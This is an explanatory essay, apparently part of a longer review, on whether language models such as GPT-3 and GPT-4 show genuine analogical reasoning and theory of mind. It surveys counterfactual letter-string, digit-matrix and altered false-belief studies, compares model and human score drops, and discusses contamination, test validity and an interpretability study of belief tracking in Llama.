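In *Response*, a commentary first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) argued that the letter strings might not have been new to GPT-3. Webb and colleagues had conceded during peer review that several webpages discuss such problems and that GPT-3 might have been trained on some of those pages. ChatGPT produced an example of a "copycat problem" when Hodel and West asked for one, but they treated this as only circumstantial evidence because ChatGPT had been trained on more data than GPT-3.

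They then printed an alphabet in random order, beginning x y l k w b f z, and doubled the size of the step. In this alphabet, xylk becomes xylb, because b comes two places after k. GPT-3 received 50 problems of each kind, and 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington solved problems of the same kinds.

GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change. It did about as well as before only on deleting a repeated letter and sorting, which require only letters already in the string. The students did about as well on the changed problems as on the originals, although Webb had expected people to find the new problems much harder too.

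To check that GPT-3 could handle an invented alphabet, Hodel and West also tested it on the shuffled alphabet with ordinary single steps. They counted the check as passed if GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, and they reported that it did so on every kind of change except moving the first letter back. This standard is lenient, because a model could lose two-thirds of its accuracy from the shuffled alphabet alone and still pass.

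In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) kept the single step and varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and also wrote short alphabets of symbols. Both challenges drew on *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which introduced the term "counterfactual task". *Reasoning or Reciting?* found that models usually beat chance under unfamiliar rules but did worse than under the usual ones.

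Suppose an alphabet swaps e and m, so that it begins a b c d m f g and later runs j k l e n. Replacing the last letter of abcd with the next letter in this alphabet gives abcm, and the same change turns ijkl into ijke. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer ijkm instead.

However, the answer ijkm also follows from the literal rule "replace the last letter with m". A different example would separate the two mistakes. If pqrs becomes pqrt, ijke is still the best answer and reciting the ordinary alphabet still gives ijkm, but the literal rule gives ijkt.

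### People and models across the alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell's first study had 136 human participants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) increased the number to 263 and added the harder problems. The table gives the average accuracy across all alphabets.

| Differences in form between the example and the new string | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
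|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level from the ordinary alphabet to the symbols. All three models did worse when letters had been moved within the alphabet, and worse again with symbols. Part of the second drop may be because the symbol problems at this level only involved moving the last symbol forward or the first symbol back, whereas the letter problems also included deletions and other changes.

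The averages make the models look slightly better than they were. Symbol problems made up 14% of people's answers in the first row but only 2% of each model's. In the second row, GPT-3's average is almost level with people's, but it excludes the symbol problems, on which people did badly, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on them. People and models both did poorly in every alphabet when problems had three differences in form, so they differed mostly on the easy problems.

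People also outscored the models on the simplest problems in the *ordinary* alphabet, contrary to Webb and colleagues' result. GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies, but people scored higher in Lewis and Mitchell's. Their participants were online workers who would lose their $7 payment if they failed the attention checks, while Webb and colleagues' were students who took part for course credit. GPT-3's original lead therefore depended partly on which people it was compared with.

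Lewis and Mitchell sorted a sample of wrong answers to compare the errors of people and models. About 39% of people's errors followed a different rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The two models more often applied a rule that contradicted the example, or gave an answer with no discernible rule. Some of their errors came from using the ordinary alphabet instead of the printed one, a mistake few people made.

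*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) included both children and adults. Lewis and Mitchell report that several language models did poorly compared with people on its altered letter strings.

### A moved gap and a reordered choice

Lewis and Mitchell made similar changes to two of the other tasks. A digit matrix might have the rows 3 5 7, 1 3 5 and 5 7 _, where each number is two more than the one to its left, so the missing number is 9. In the original problems, the gap is always in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols, and they tested 301 people.

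| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Gap in a random cell | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original matrices but lost over 30 percentage points when the gap moved. In a separate check, GPT-4 could still locate the missing cell in all nine positions, while GPT-3.5 managed six. When the gap is in the last cell, the answer is the next thing in the text, but a gap in the middle also requires working from what comes after it. This may be why the models did so much worse.

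The models had hardly any trouble with symbols in the matrices, although they had struggled with them in the letter strings. But the symbol matrices left out rules about increasing or decreasing numbers, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining problems can be solved by noticing, for example, that the same three items appear in every row. Together, the two results suggest that the models have trouble using an unfamiliar order rather than with unfamiliar symbols themselves.

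For the story analogies, Lewis and Mitchell used the same 18 problems as Webb and colleagues. In one, a mule called Julius suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to get some to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the other story, she wants the records, can't afford them and consoles herself by thinking they are probably boring.

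GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the matching story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. Webb and colleagues' own data had shown the same bias, with 16 and 11 correct. People scored 78% in either order. The order effect shows a weakness in how GPT-4 chose, but its overall accuracy was still higher than people's, at 86%.

In many of the problems, the matching story also followed the original sentence by sentence, which offered a shortcut. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the matching stories to remove this similarity, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. They caution that 18 stories are too few to establish that rewording hurts GPT-4 more than it hurts people.

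### The reply: counting letters

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) first objected that their critics had misunderstood the original materials. They said that they had invented the digit matrices for their original study, and that it was implausible that problems linking letter strings to "cold cool warm" were already on the internet. This is a good argument against recall of particular items, but a weaker one against the broader concern that GPT-3's methods worked only in familiar formats, since moving the gap in a matrix later caused a large drop in performance.

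They argued mainly that problems in a shuffled alphabet require the solver to find each letter's position by counting along a list, and language models are known to count badly. A model might therefore understand the analogy and still fail because it miscounts.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested the idea on a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and published the final results in PNAS Nexus (2025). The problems used Hodel and West's alphabet, with steps of one and two, and about 100 people solved each set. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. The code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the code was responsible for the improvement. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing without code helped a little, but its accuracy stayed well below people's.

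The preprint's error counts show where code helped. GPT-4 attempted ten problems of each kind at each step size.

| Change | Correct, step of one | Correct, step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Delete a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that doesn't belong | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
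| **Total** | **40 of 60** | **30 of 60** |

GPT-4's average of 58% was at human level, but its results varied widely by kind of problem. It solved nearly all the problems about moving a letter, where comparing positions reveals the change directly, but none of the 20 about replacing a wrong letter. In 16 of those 20, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example, a kind of mistake people make too. Webb and colleagues describe GPT-4's pattern of results across the six kinds of change as reasonably close to people's, apart from the one success in ten at the top right of the table.

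In the nine failures there, GPT-4 assumed that the step in the example was one and didn't use code to measure it. It did measure the step in the problem it got right. Webb and colleagues see this as further evidence that counting was the difficulty. But a model following the usual pattern for such problems would also assume a step of one, and a model that counted better would make the same mistake if it didn't measure the step.

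Contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement. Hodel and West's problems were already public when OpenAI collected this model's training data, so Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with code on a new shuffled alphabet, and it did about as well as before.

### Does the successor check answer the counting objection?

Before Webb and colleagues published their reply, Lewis and Mitchell had already tested whether the models could find their way around an invented alphabet. They printed the alphabet and asked for the letter after or before a given one. In the alphabet with e and m exchanged, the letter after l is e. For pairs that included a moved letter, the models were correct this often:

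| Question | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which letter comes next? | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| Which letter comes before? | not tested | 75% | 97% |

GPT-4 could therefore move one letter in either direction almost without error, yet it solved only 45.2% of the simplest analogies. An inability to find the next letter can't explain its low score. That inability could explain some of GPT-3's errors, and more of GPT-3.5's when the change went backwards.

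To solve the analogy, the model also has to notice that m comes straight after d in the printed alphabet before it can apply the same relation to l. The check doesn't test this, because the question already names the relation. Webb and colleagues came closer by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were. For distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time. With so few possible answers, a score that low may be partly due to the form of the question.

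This result supports Webb and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 had trouble with distances. It is less clear whether that trouble is separate from trouble with analogy. Lewis and Mitchell reply that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter of the alphabet and p the twenty-first to see that one letter follows another. They point out that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately excluded arithmetic from letter-string problems. They are right that a step of one requires no counting, since the solver only has to look at the letter after d. Identifying the relation between two letters is also a large part of what the analogy is supposed to measure. A model that can take a step when asked but can't recognise one in an example therefore lacks more than the ability to count.

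Counting better explains the results on Hodel and West's double steps. The successor check doesn't cover double steps, and Webb and colleagues' participants also found them significantly harder than single steps. The students in Hodel and West's study did about equally well with double steps in the shuffled alphabet and single steps in the ordinary one, so the two human samples differ in how much difficulty the larger step adds.

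Counting can't explain GPT-4's results on the matrices with a moved gap. These matrices use the same digits and rules as the originals, and GPT-4 could locate the gap.

### Does running code test the same ability?

In the example Webb and colleagues give, the string qahv becomes qahm, and GPT-4 has to make the same change to kwbf. It wrote code to look up the letters' positions, which turned the first two strings into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. It then identified the change as a two-place shift in the last letter and wrote more code to apply that shift to kwbf, which gave the correct answer, kwbt.

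Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or suggested that positions mattered. It restated the problem in a suitable form and identified the rule on its own, which a model that was only reproducing the ordinary alphabet could not have done. Webb and colleagues add that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that analogy often works this way.

But Lewis and Mitchell invented alphabets so that a model could not rely on a well-known sequence, and restating the problem in code replaces the unfamiliar sequence with a very familiar one, the counting numbers. Finding what follows 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 is an ordinary number puzzle. Besides counting, the code in the printed example applied the rule and produced the final string.

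*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review of the field, attributes the models' failure on new alphabets to trouble with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation. If re-representation is part of the ability being tested, GPT-4 showed that ability when it could use code but mostly did not when it had to work with the letters directly. This is good evidence that GPT-4 with a code interpreter can solve such analogies, but much weaker evidence about the original claim, which concerned GPT-3 answering immediately without tools.

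Researchers could isolate the counting more simply by printing each letter's position beside it, as in "1 x, 2 y, 3 l", and giving the problems to a model that cannot run code. If counting was the only obstacle, the model should do about as well as it does in the ordinary alphabet. If it still did worse, it would be having trouble finding or applying the relation itself. Neither side appears to have tried this, and Webb and colleagues did not test the code-running model on the symbol alphabets.

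### Reasoning models

There appear to be no published results on permuted alphabets for reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. Lewis and Mitchell left such models for later work because the original claim was about solving problems without intermediate steps. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a 2026 review, still relies on their results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when discussing letter strings.

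The closest study, *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 on matrix problems with longer rules and wider ranges of values. Those problems come from a nonverbal intelligence test and don't require the solver to learn a new order, so they can't substitute for problems in an invented alphabet.

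Reasoning models would be a useful test of the counting explanation because they can write out the printed alphabet, number the letters and check each step before answering, without running code. GPT-4 gained only a little from written reasoning, but it was not a reasoning model. If a reasoning model solved the single-step problems but still failed when the gap in a matrix moved, counting would explain the letter-string failures, and the matrix failures would need a separate explanation.

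## What a collapse under small changes does and does not show

Moving the gap in a digit matrix cut GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points but didn't lower people's. Most of the other small changes also lowered at least one model's scores, but some lowered people's scores too, and several have never been tried on people.

The table compares ten changes from the earlier cases. Some of its figures are the probability of a word in a single unfinished sentence, and others are percentages calculated over many problems.

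| Task | Change | Models | People | Leading explanation | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wason cards, vowel rule | Same cards, new order | GPT-3 went from right to wrong | Not tested | Recall of a famous problem | No test found |
| Popcorn story | Transparent bag | GPT-3.5 gave the right word 99%, then the wrong word 95% | Not tested | Missing step from looking to recognising | Three of four reasoning models got full marks on a similar story |
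| Cat story | Transparent containers | GPT-3.5 gave the right word 98%, then the wrong word 94% | Also did poorly | Familiar plot, or a question about the moment before John sees the cat | Reasoning models scored 0 to 0.5 out of 1 |
| Cat story | Phone call about the move | GPT-3.5 gave the right word 98%, then the wrong word 97% | Did better | Familiar plot | All four reasoning models got full marks |
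| Faux pas | Harmless remark instead of a hurtful one | LLaMA2-70B reported an offence 100% of the time in both | Reported one 84%, then 19% of the time | Habit of expecting an offence | No test found |
| Bat and ball | "More than the ball" becomes "more than the bat" | GPT-3 answered $0.10 both times | Not tested | Familiar problem, or a word read as a misprint | No test found |
| Linda problem | Solved example about Bob instead of Linda | Mistral Large lost 54 points; GPT-4o showed no detectable change | Not tested | Order of the options, or the familiar name | No test found |
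| Wason cards, duties | Arbitrary rule instead of a duty | Qwen 3 32B fell from 99% to 60% | Also do worse: 15% against 6% in a study with other rules | Familiar content | Qwen 3 is a recent reasoning model |
| Letter strings | Shuffled alphabet and double steps | GPT-3 fell below 10% on four of six kinds | About the same as before | Trouble comparing positions | GPT-4 with code matched people; no reasoning-model results found |
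| Digit matrices | Gap in a random cell | GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7% | 71.5%, then 77.1% | Having to use what comes after the gap | No test found |

Newer models have stopped making some of these errors. GPT-3.5 got the phone-call problem wrong, but the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested all solved their version of it. People also make some of the other errors, and they did poorly on the transparent-container problems in tests by Strachan and colleagues.

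GPT-4's failure on transparent contents stories seems to have a more specific cause, which is that the model did not infer that Anna would recognise what was inside the container. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 90% when Pi and colleagues added a sentence saying that Anna looks at the container and recognises what is inside. They report gains in 13 of the 14 stories, which would be unlikely if the extra sentence had only changed the answers at random.

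Some newer models also collapse. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on famous puzzles but tended to fail versions that Malek and colleagues had edited to make the answer obvious.

### One failure against many passes

Ullman argues against giving a model a good grade just because it passes twenty tests and fails only one. He imagines a machine that someone claims has learned to multiply, while others suspect it has memorised a list of answers. It gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99%, but Ullman thinks averaging the results would be a mistake, because a general method for multiplying should also work on larger numbers.

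He is right about the average. A machine that can multiply and a machine with a list would both answer the 100 easy questions correctly, so those questions can't tell the two apart. The long multiplication can. How strongly a wrong answer favours the list depends on how often a machine that can multiply would get the problem wrong anyway:

strength of the evidence = *P*(wrong answer, given a list) / *P*(wrong answer, given a general method).

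Suppose a machine that looks up answers in a list fails 99% of long multiplications. If a machine with a general method fails only 5% of them, a wrong answer is about 20 times as probable from the machine with the list. If the machine with the general method fails half the time, a wrong answer is only about twice as probable from the machine with the list, so it is weak evidence that a machine is using a list.

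Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. They have to work out 42,600, 12,780 and 213, remember all three and add them to get 55,593. Someone who answers 55,493 has probably slipped in the addition, while someone who answers 25 doesn't seem to be multiplying these numbers at all. Slips should be occasional, and rarer with pencil and paper, whereas a person without a method will keep failing on similar problems.

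By this standard, GPT-3.5's errors on the altered false-belief stories were not ordinary slips. It preferred the wrong word in 15 of 16 cases, usually the word from the familiar version of the story. Claude's mistake about the box that Jake had packed himself looks more like a slip, because Claude corrected it when asked why.

LLaMA2-70B's results on the faux pas test fit Ullman's argument best. Six stories, each with a harmless remark, showed that the model tended to report offences, which no number of additional standard stories would have revealed.

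The multiplication example oversimplifies the choice, because a machine that fails on 213 × 261 might still multiply two-digit numbers it has never seen. It would then have a method that works over a limited range, which is more than a memorised list but less than a general ability. GPT-3.5 may have had a similarly limited method for false beliefs. It followed one story correctly when John watched Mark move the cat, but not when Mark phoned to say he would move it. To find the limits of a method, researchers need items of intermediate difficulty as well as dramatic failures.

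Ullman also recommends strongly presuming that models have no theory of mind, because people attribute minds too readily, even to the wind. That argument is about how much evidence to demand, and someone who rejects it can still agree that passing 100 easy questions doesn't make up for failing the one that matters.

### Explaining a collapse

A model that has memorised published items should do well on them and badly on new items that follow the same rule. GPT-3.5 did worse on Strachan and colleagues' new faux pas stories than on the published ones, which is consistent with memorisation. The new stories were not harder in general, since people found them slightly easier. But GPT-3.5 had also done badly on the published stories, so Strachan and colleagues doubt that familiarity explains the difference.

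Memorization of particular stories is a poor explanation for GPT-3.5's early success on false-belief tasks, because Kosinski's assistants wrote new stories for the test. Memorization is more plausible for GPT-3 on the well-known Wason card problem, where reordering the cards was enough to change its answer.

A shortcut can still work after a task is reworded. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could answer that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Replacing the fork with a spoon wouldn't expose this shortcut, but having Anne leave the fork in the bedroom would. The evidence for a shortcut is that a model passes new items when the shortcut gives the right answer and makes the predicted error when it doesn't.

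A model's performance can collapse even when it has the tested ability, because the task also makes auxiliary demands, which are demands on other abilities. Developmental psychologists have long had this problem with children, who may fail a task because they can't remember all of it, can't hold back a response or don't understand the question. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

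*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes auxiliary demands from the difficulty of the ability being tested. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a problem harder, while putting the same numbers into a story adds a reading task. Removing the story would give a purer measure of arithmetic without making the arithmetic easier.

Hu and Frank tested the idea on 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models Webb and colleagues' digit matrices and Hagendorff and colleagues' reflection problems in two formats. In one, the model had to write the answer. In the other, which they consider less demanding, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of answers. Accuracy was generally higher with fixed answers, and this advantage tended to be smaller in larger models, though the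 trend was statistically clear only for the matrices. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that its ability on the matrices appeared earlier with fixed answers than when it had to write them.

Guessing may account for part of the gap. On the reflection problems, the fixed answers were the correct one and the tempting one. A model that understood nothing would choose correctly about half the time but almost never write the right number by chance, so it would show a large gap without having any hidden ability. The small models' results make this a real concern, because these models gave the correct answer slightly more probability than the tempting one but gave strange answers much more than either.

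The experiment shows that the answer format can change a score while the problem stays the same, but not that added demands caused any of the collapses in the table. To show a causal link, researchers have to remove the suspected demand and leave the tested inference to the model. Webb and colleagues tried this by letting GPT-4 count with code, and Pi and colleagues by stating that Anna recognises the ice cream. In both cases, the help may also have removed part of the reasoning that the task was meant to test.

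Researchers can also test the memory demand separately. De Haan and colleagues gave their models the Imposing Memory test, which uses long stories and asks about both the characters' mental states and plain facts. The models made slightly more than twice as many errors about mental states as about facts, so poor memory for the story was probably not the whole problem. But the errors about mental states were all on the same questions, which may just have been hard.

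*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same logic to newer tests with more characters and longer chains of events. A model can fail these tests because it loses track of where everything is, before it has to reason about beliefs. If reasoning about beliefs is the main obstacle, the model should still make many errors when researchers have verified that it tracked the events correctly.

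Written stories can also mislead because readers treat a trivial detail as a clue. Hu and colleagues illustrate this by adding to the transparent-bag story that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. This would be obvious and unimportant to a child watching a puppet show about a sealed bag, but in writing it suggests that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues admit the example is contrived, but they find a similar cue in Shapira and colleagues' story about the mislabelled hard drive. The narrator introduces the false label with "Yet, confusingly", which leads the reader to expect someone to be confused, although the engineer knows to ignore the label.

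Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them pay too much attention to such cues. People may be better at ignoring them, especially when they know they are taking a test. The explanation would gain support if removing the word "confusingly", without changing any facts in the story, raised a model's score. The support would be stronger if the word also misled people. Hu and colleagues did not run this experiment.

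Someone deciding whether to rely on a model has less need to know which explanation is right. Hu and colleagues accept that the strictest tests may be appropriate for an application that could cause emotional or physical harm, where the model has to handle whatever complications arise. They want purer tests when the aim is to understand the model.

### Subtracting people's drop

If small changes never affected people, a model's drop would be enough. Since some do, the useful comparison is the model's drop minus people's drop on the same change:

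*D* = (*M*<sub>original</sub> − *M*<sub>altered</sub>) − (*H*<sub>original</sub> − *H*<sub>altered</sub>),

where *M* is the model's accuracy and *H* is people's. Lewis and Mitchell tested both on digit matrices, so their results give all four numbers. For GPT-4 and the moved gap:

*D* = (81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1) = 33.3 − (−5.6) = 38.9 percentage points.

People's drop is negative because they did slightly better on the altered problems. When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4 lost 1.8 points and people lost 1.1, so *D* was only 0.7. GPT-4 therefore struggled with the moved gap, which people didn't, and had no comparable problem with symbols.

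With the sample sizes that Lewis and Mitchell report, the first result, a difference of 39 points, has a 95% confidence interval of about 34 to 43 points. This interval is too narrow because it treats every answer as independent, although each person solved several problems and the same few rules generated them all. Still, the uncertainty would have to be much larger for the interval to include zero.

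A large *D* rules out the explanation that the change made the problem harder for everyone, but it does not explain why the model's performance fell more than people's did. GPT-4 may have had trouble using numbers that came after the gap, whereas a person sees the whole grid at once. Whether that difficulty counts as a failure of analogy or an auxiliary demand depends on what the matrices are supposed to measure.

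A *D* near zero can mean that the model and people both coped with the change, as they did with the symbols, or that both did badly. The four scores show which happened. If both did badly, the item may be confusing, or people and the model may share the same habit.

Percentage points can also mislead when people start with a low score. On the Wason cards, about 15% of people would solve a typical realistic problem and 6% an arbitrary one, a drop of 9 points. Qwen 3 32B dropped 39 points between duties and arbitrary rules. That gives a *D* of 30, yet people lost three-fifths of their correct answers and Qwen only about two-fifths. (The two studies used different rules, so this is an illustration of the problem and not a fair comparison.)

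Odds are often better for comparing groups that start at different levels, and Webb and colleagues used them to report their letter-string results. GPT-3 did better than the students overall, but its odds of a correct answer fell more with each additional difference in form between the example and the new string. Each difference multiplied the odds by 0.51 for GPT-3 and by 0.66 for the students. This pattern was already in the results that supported GPT-3's ability, before anyone tested it with a shuffled alphabet.

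The choice of changes can bias *D* too. Binz and Schulz designed their altered vignettes to confuse GPT-3, and a researcher who tries many changes may report the ones that make the model fail. Such changes will tend to lower that model's scores more than people's, because they weren't chosen to confuse people. The comparison is fairer when researchers choose the changes before seeing any answers, as Pi and colleagues did for their main experiment.

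### After an altered story becomes public

Publishing a failure gives developers a chance to correct it, and the correction may be very narrow. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They compare it to a multiplication program that stores every problem it gets wrong, together with the correct answer, so that its score keeps rising even though it still can't multiply.

A developer could do this by training the model further on the failed items or by adding examples to the instructions the model receives. Hu and colleagues are especially worried about models available only through a company's servers. The company can change such a model without changing its name, so a later test may seem to show that the same model has become better at reasoning. The company may also have received the test items when researchers first ran them.

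Success on an old alteration is ambiguous. Ullman's transparent bag has been public since 2023. A model that now answers "popcorn" may have become better at working out what Sam can see, or it may have learned that stories with transparent bags have a different answer. De Haan and colleagues avoided Ullman's wording by writing new stories, but they kept seven of his eight kinds of change, and a model could have learned those as well.

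Related changes can help distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose the bag is opaque but torn, and popcorn is falling out. A model that has learned only about transparent bags should go back to answering according to the label. Ullman tried something similar with the cat story, hiding the cat in an opaque box with its tail sticking out, and GPT-3.5 still got it wrong. If a newer model handled many such cases that it had never seen, it wouldn't matter much that it had first learned from a published example, since children also learn from being corrected.

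New items are the simplest remedy, but they need testing too. De Haan and colleagues had only one story for each change, and the expected answer to some was debatable. A new item may also be harder or easier than the old one, which is another reason to test people on both. Once researchers have sent an item to a company's model, they can't be sure it will be new to the next version.

Programs can produce new items in large numbers. Lewis and Mitchell made 28 shuffled alphabets and hundreds of problems from them, far more than anyone is likely to have published. But a model can learn the template behind generated items, as GPT-3 did with Hagendorff and colleagues' price problems. Ullman didn't publish a benchmark for this reason, and he apologised in a footnote because his own paper probably added to the problem.

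How serious this is depends on the task. If a model had learned a procedure that works for any shuffled alphabet, it would have most of the ability that letter-string problems are meant to test, at least for the kinds of change it had practised. But learning a rule about transparent bags would give a model very little of the ability that false-belief stories are meant to test.

Hu and colleagues recommend open models whose weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Anyone can keep a copy and rerun the same test years later. Strachan and colleagues included LLaMA2 partly for this reason. OpenAI withdrew closed models before two teams (Lewis and Mitchell; Pi and colleagues) had finished testing them.

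A model with fixed weights can't later be trained on a test item, but the item may already be in its training data. Checking requires access to that data, which few developers publish. The training data is public for Pythia and OLMo, two of the model families that Hu and Frank used, so researchers can search it for a particular story. The largest Pythia and OLMo models that Hu and Frank tested had 12 billion and 7 billion parameters, respectively, and an uncontaminated result from models of that size can't show how a much larger closed model passed the same test.

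## Whether a test validated on people is valid for a model

A newly written story reduces the risk that a model has seen the answer, but researchers still have to decide what a correct answer means. Kosinski argued that either the models that pass false-belief tasks have theory of mind, or the tasks don't measure it, in which case psychologists should also reconsider their conclusions about children. Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that a task can be a valid test of theory of mind in children but not in machines.

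### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski's argument is somewhat persuasive because psychologists can't observe a child's reasoning about beliefs either. They infer it from the child's answers, so anyone who refuses to draw the same inference about a model should give a reason. Kosinski cites Alan Turing, who pointed out in 1950 that nobody has direct evidence of other people's thinking and that people politely assume it anyway. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a reliable way to predict its behavior. On both views, a system's behavior matters more than its inner workings.

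These views still set a demanding standard for behaviour. Someone who predicted GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's altered stories by assuming it had theory of mind would have been wrong in 15 of 16 cases. Dennett's criterion therefore counts against attributing theory of mind to GPT-3.5, even though it scored 93% on the original tasks.

Ullman's position relies on the principle that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer, which measures fevers well. In boiling water, it gives a steady reading at the top of its scale, which reveals little about the water's temperature.

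The disagreement becomes clearer with the same kind of ratio as for Ullman's multiplication machine:

strength of the evidence = *P*(pass | ability) / *P*(pass | no ability).

Passing the same theory-of-mind task can be strong evidence that a child has theory of mind but weak evidence that a model does, because a model without it may pass by having learned how such stories usually go. As an invented example, suppose that children and models with theory of mind both pass 90% of the time, while children without it pass 10% of the time and models without it pass 60%. A pass is then nine times as likely from a child with theory of mind as from a child without it, but only 1.5 times as likely from a model with it as from a model without it.

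Kosinski's challenge still matters for psychology. If a simple rule solves a task, researchers should check whether children use it too, and some children do fail true-belief controls. Ullman's answer is also partly circular, because it defends the tests by appealing to what psychologists know about children's thinking, and some of that knowledge comes from tests like these. Psychologists have other evidence, since children also lie, keep secrets and talk about what other people think. But someone who takes Ullman's side should be able to name the evidence that would count in a machine's favour, because otherwise no result could change their mind.

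### Matching people's answers or their computations

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean only that a model's answers match people's, or also that the model reaches them through the computations people use.

The mirror test of self-recognition illustrates how a test can be valid for people but not for a machine. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and observes whether they touch their forehead after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test fails to measure self-recognition in children.

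The robot example shows that there are options besides Kosinski's two, but not that language models resemble the robot. The engineer wrote the robot's rule and knows that it has nothing to do with self-recognition, whereas nobody wrote a rule for false-belief stories into GPT-4.

Hu and colleagues observe that most claims that models have theory of mind are based on models giving the same answers as people, while the altered stories are meant to show that the computations differ. Both sides could therefore be right about the same model. Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about computations because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody can test a calculator on every multiplication problem.

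Psychologists don't agree on what computation people use to infer mental states. According to one account, people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and they run it backwards to work out the beliefs behind an action. According to another, they imagine what they would decide in the other person's place. According to a third, they read mental states more directly from what they can see. People may also use different methods at different times. Hu and colleagues note that people sometimes use a lookup table for multiplication, such as when they remember that 7 × 8 is 56. Researchers can't tell whether a model matches the human computation until they know what that computation is, but they can still investigate which computation the model uses.

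### How Llama keeps track of who knows what

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which three open-weight models from 2024 answered questions about characters' beliefs. It focuses on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

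Llama passes text through 80 layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, and it can copy information forward from earlier tokens. The researchers ran the model on two related stories, copied the numbers for a chosen token and layer from one run into the other, and recorded how the answer changed. Before the experiment, they wrote down a hypothesis about the model's procedure so they could predict the effect of each replacement.

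According to the hypothesis, Llama labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The procedure then has two main steps, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks:

1. Llama stores the labels of the matching character and container with each drink. When the question names Bob and the bottle, it uses their labels to find the label of the right drink, such as "first drink".
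2. It uses that label to go back to the drink and fetch the word "beer".

One swap provides particularly good evidence for the second step. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, which was the right answer. In the other story, the right answer was tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the numbers for the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this at a layer between 34 and 52, Llama answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories, so the copied numbers must have represented something like "the first drink". When they copied them after layer 56, Llama answered "tea", so by then it had retrieved the word itself.

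When a prompt added a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", Llama used a third lookback to give Bob access to what Carla knew. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what information this lookback retrieves, because stories with only two characters don't distinguish the possibilities.

The names, containers and drinks came from lists and varied from story to story, so memorised answers can't explain these results. Word frequency can't explain them either. Llama had a systematic way to track who had done what in these stories.

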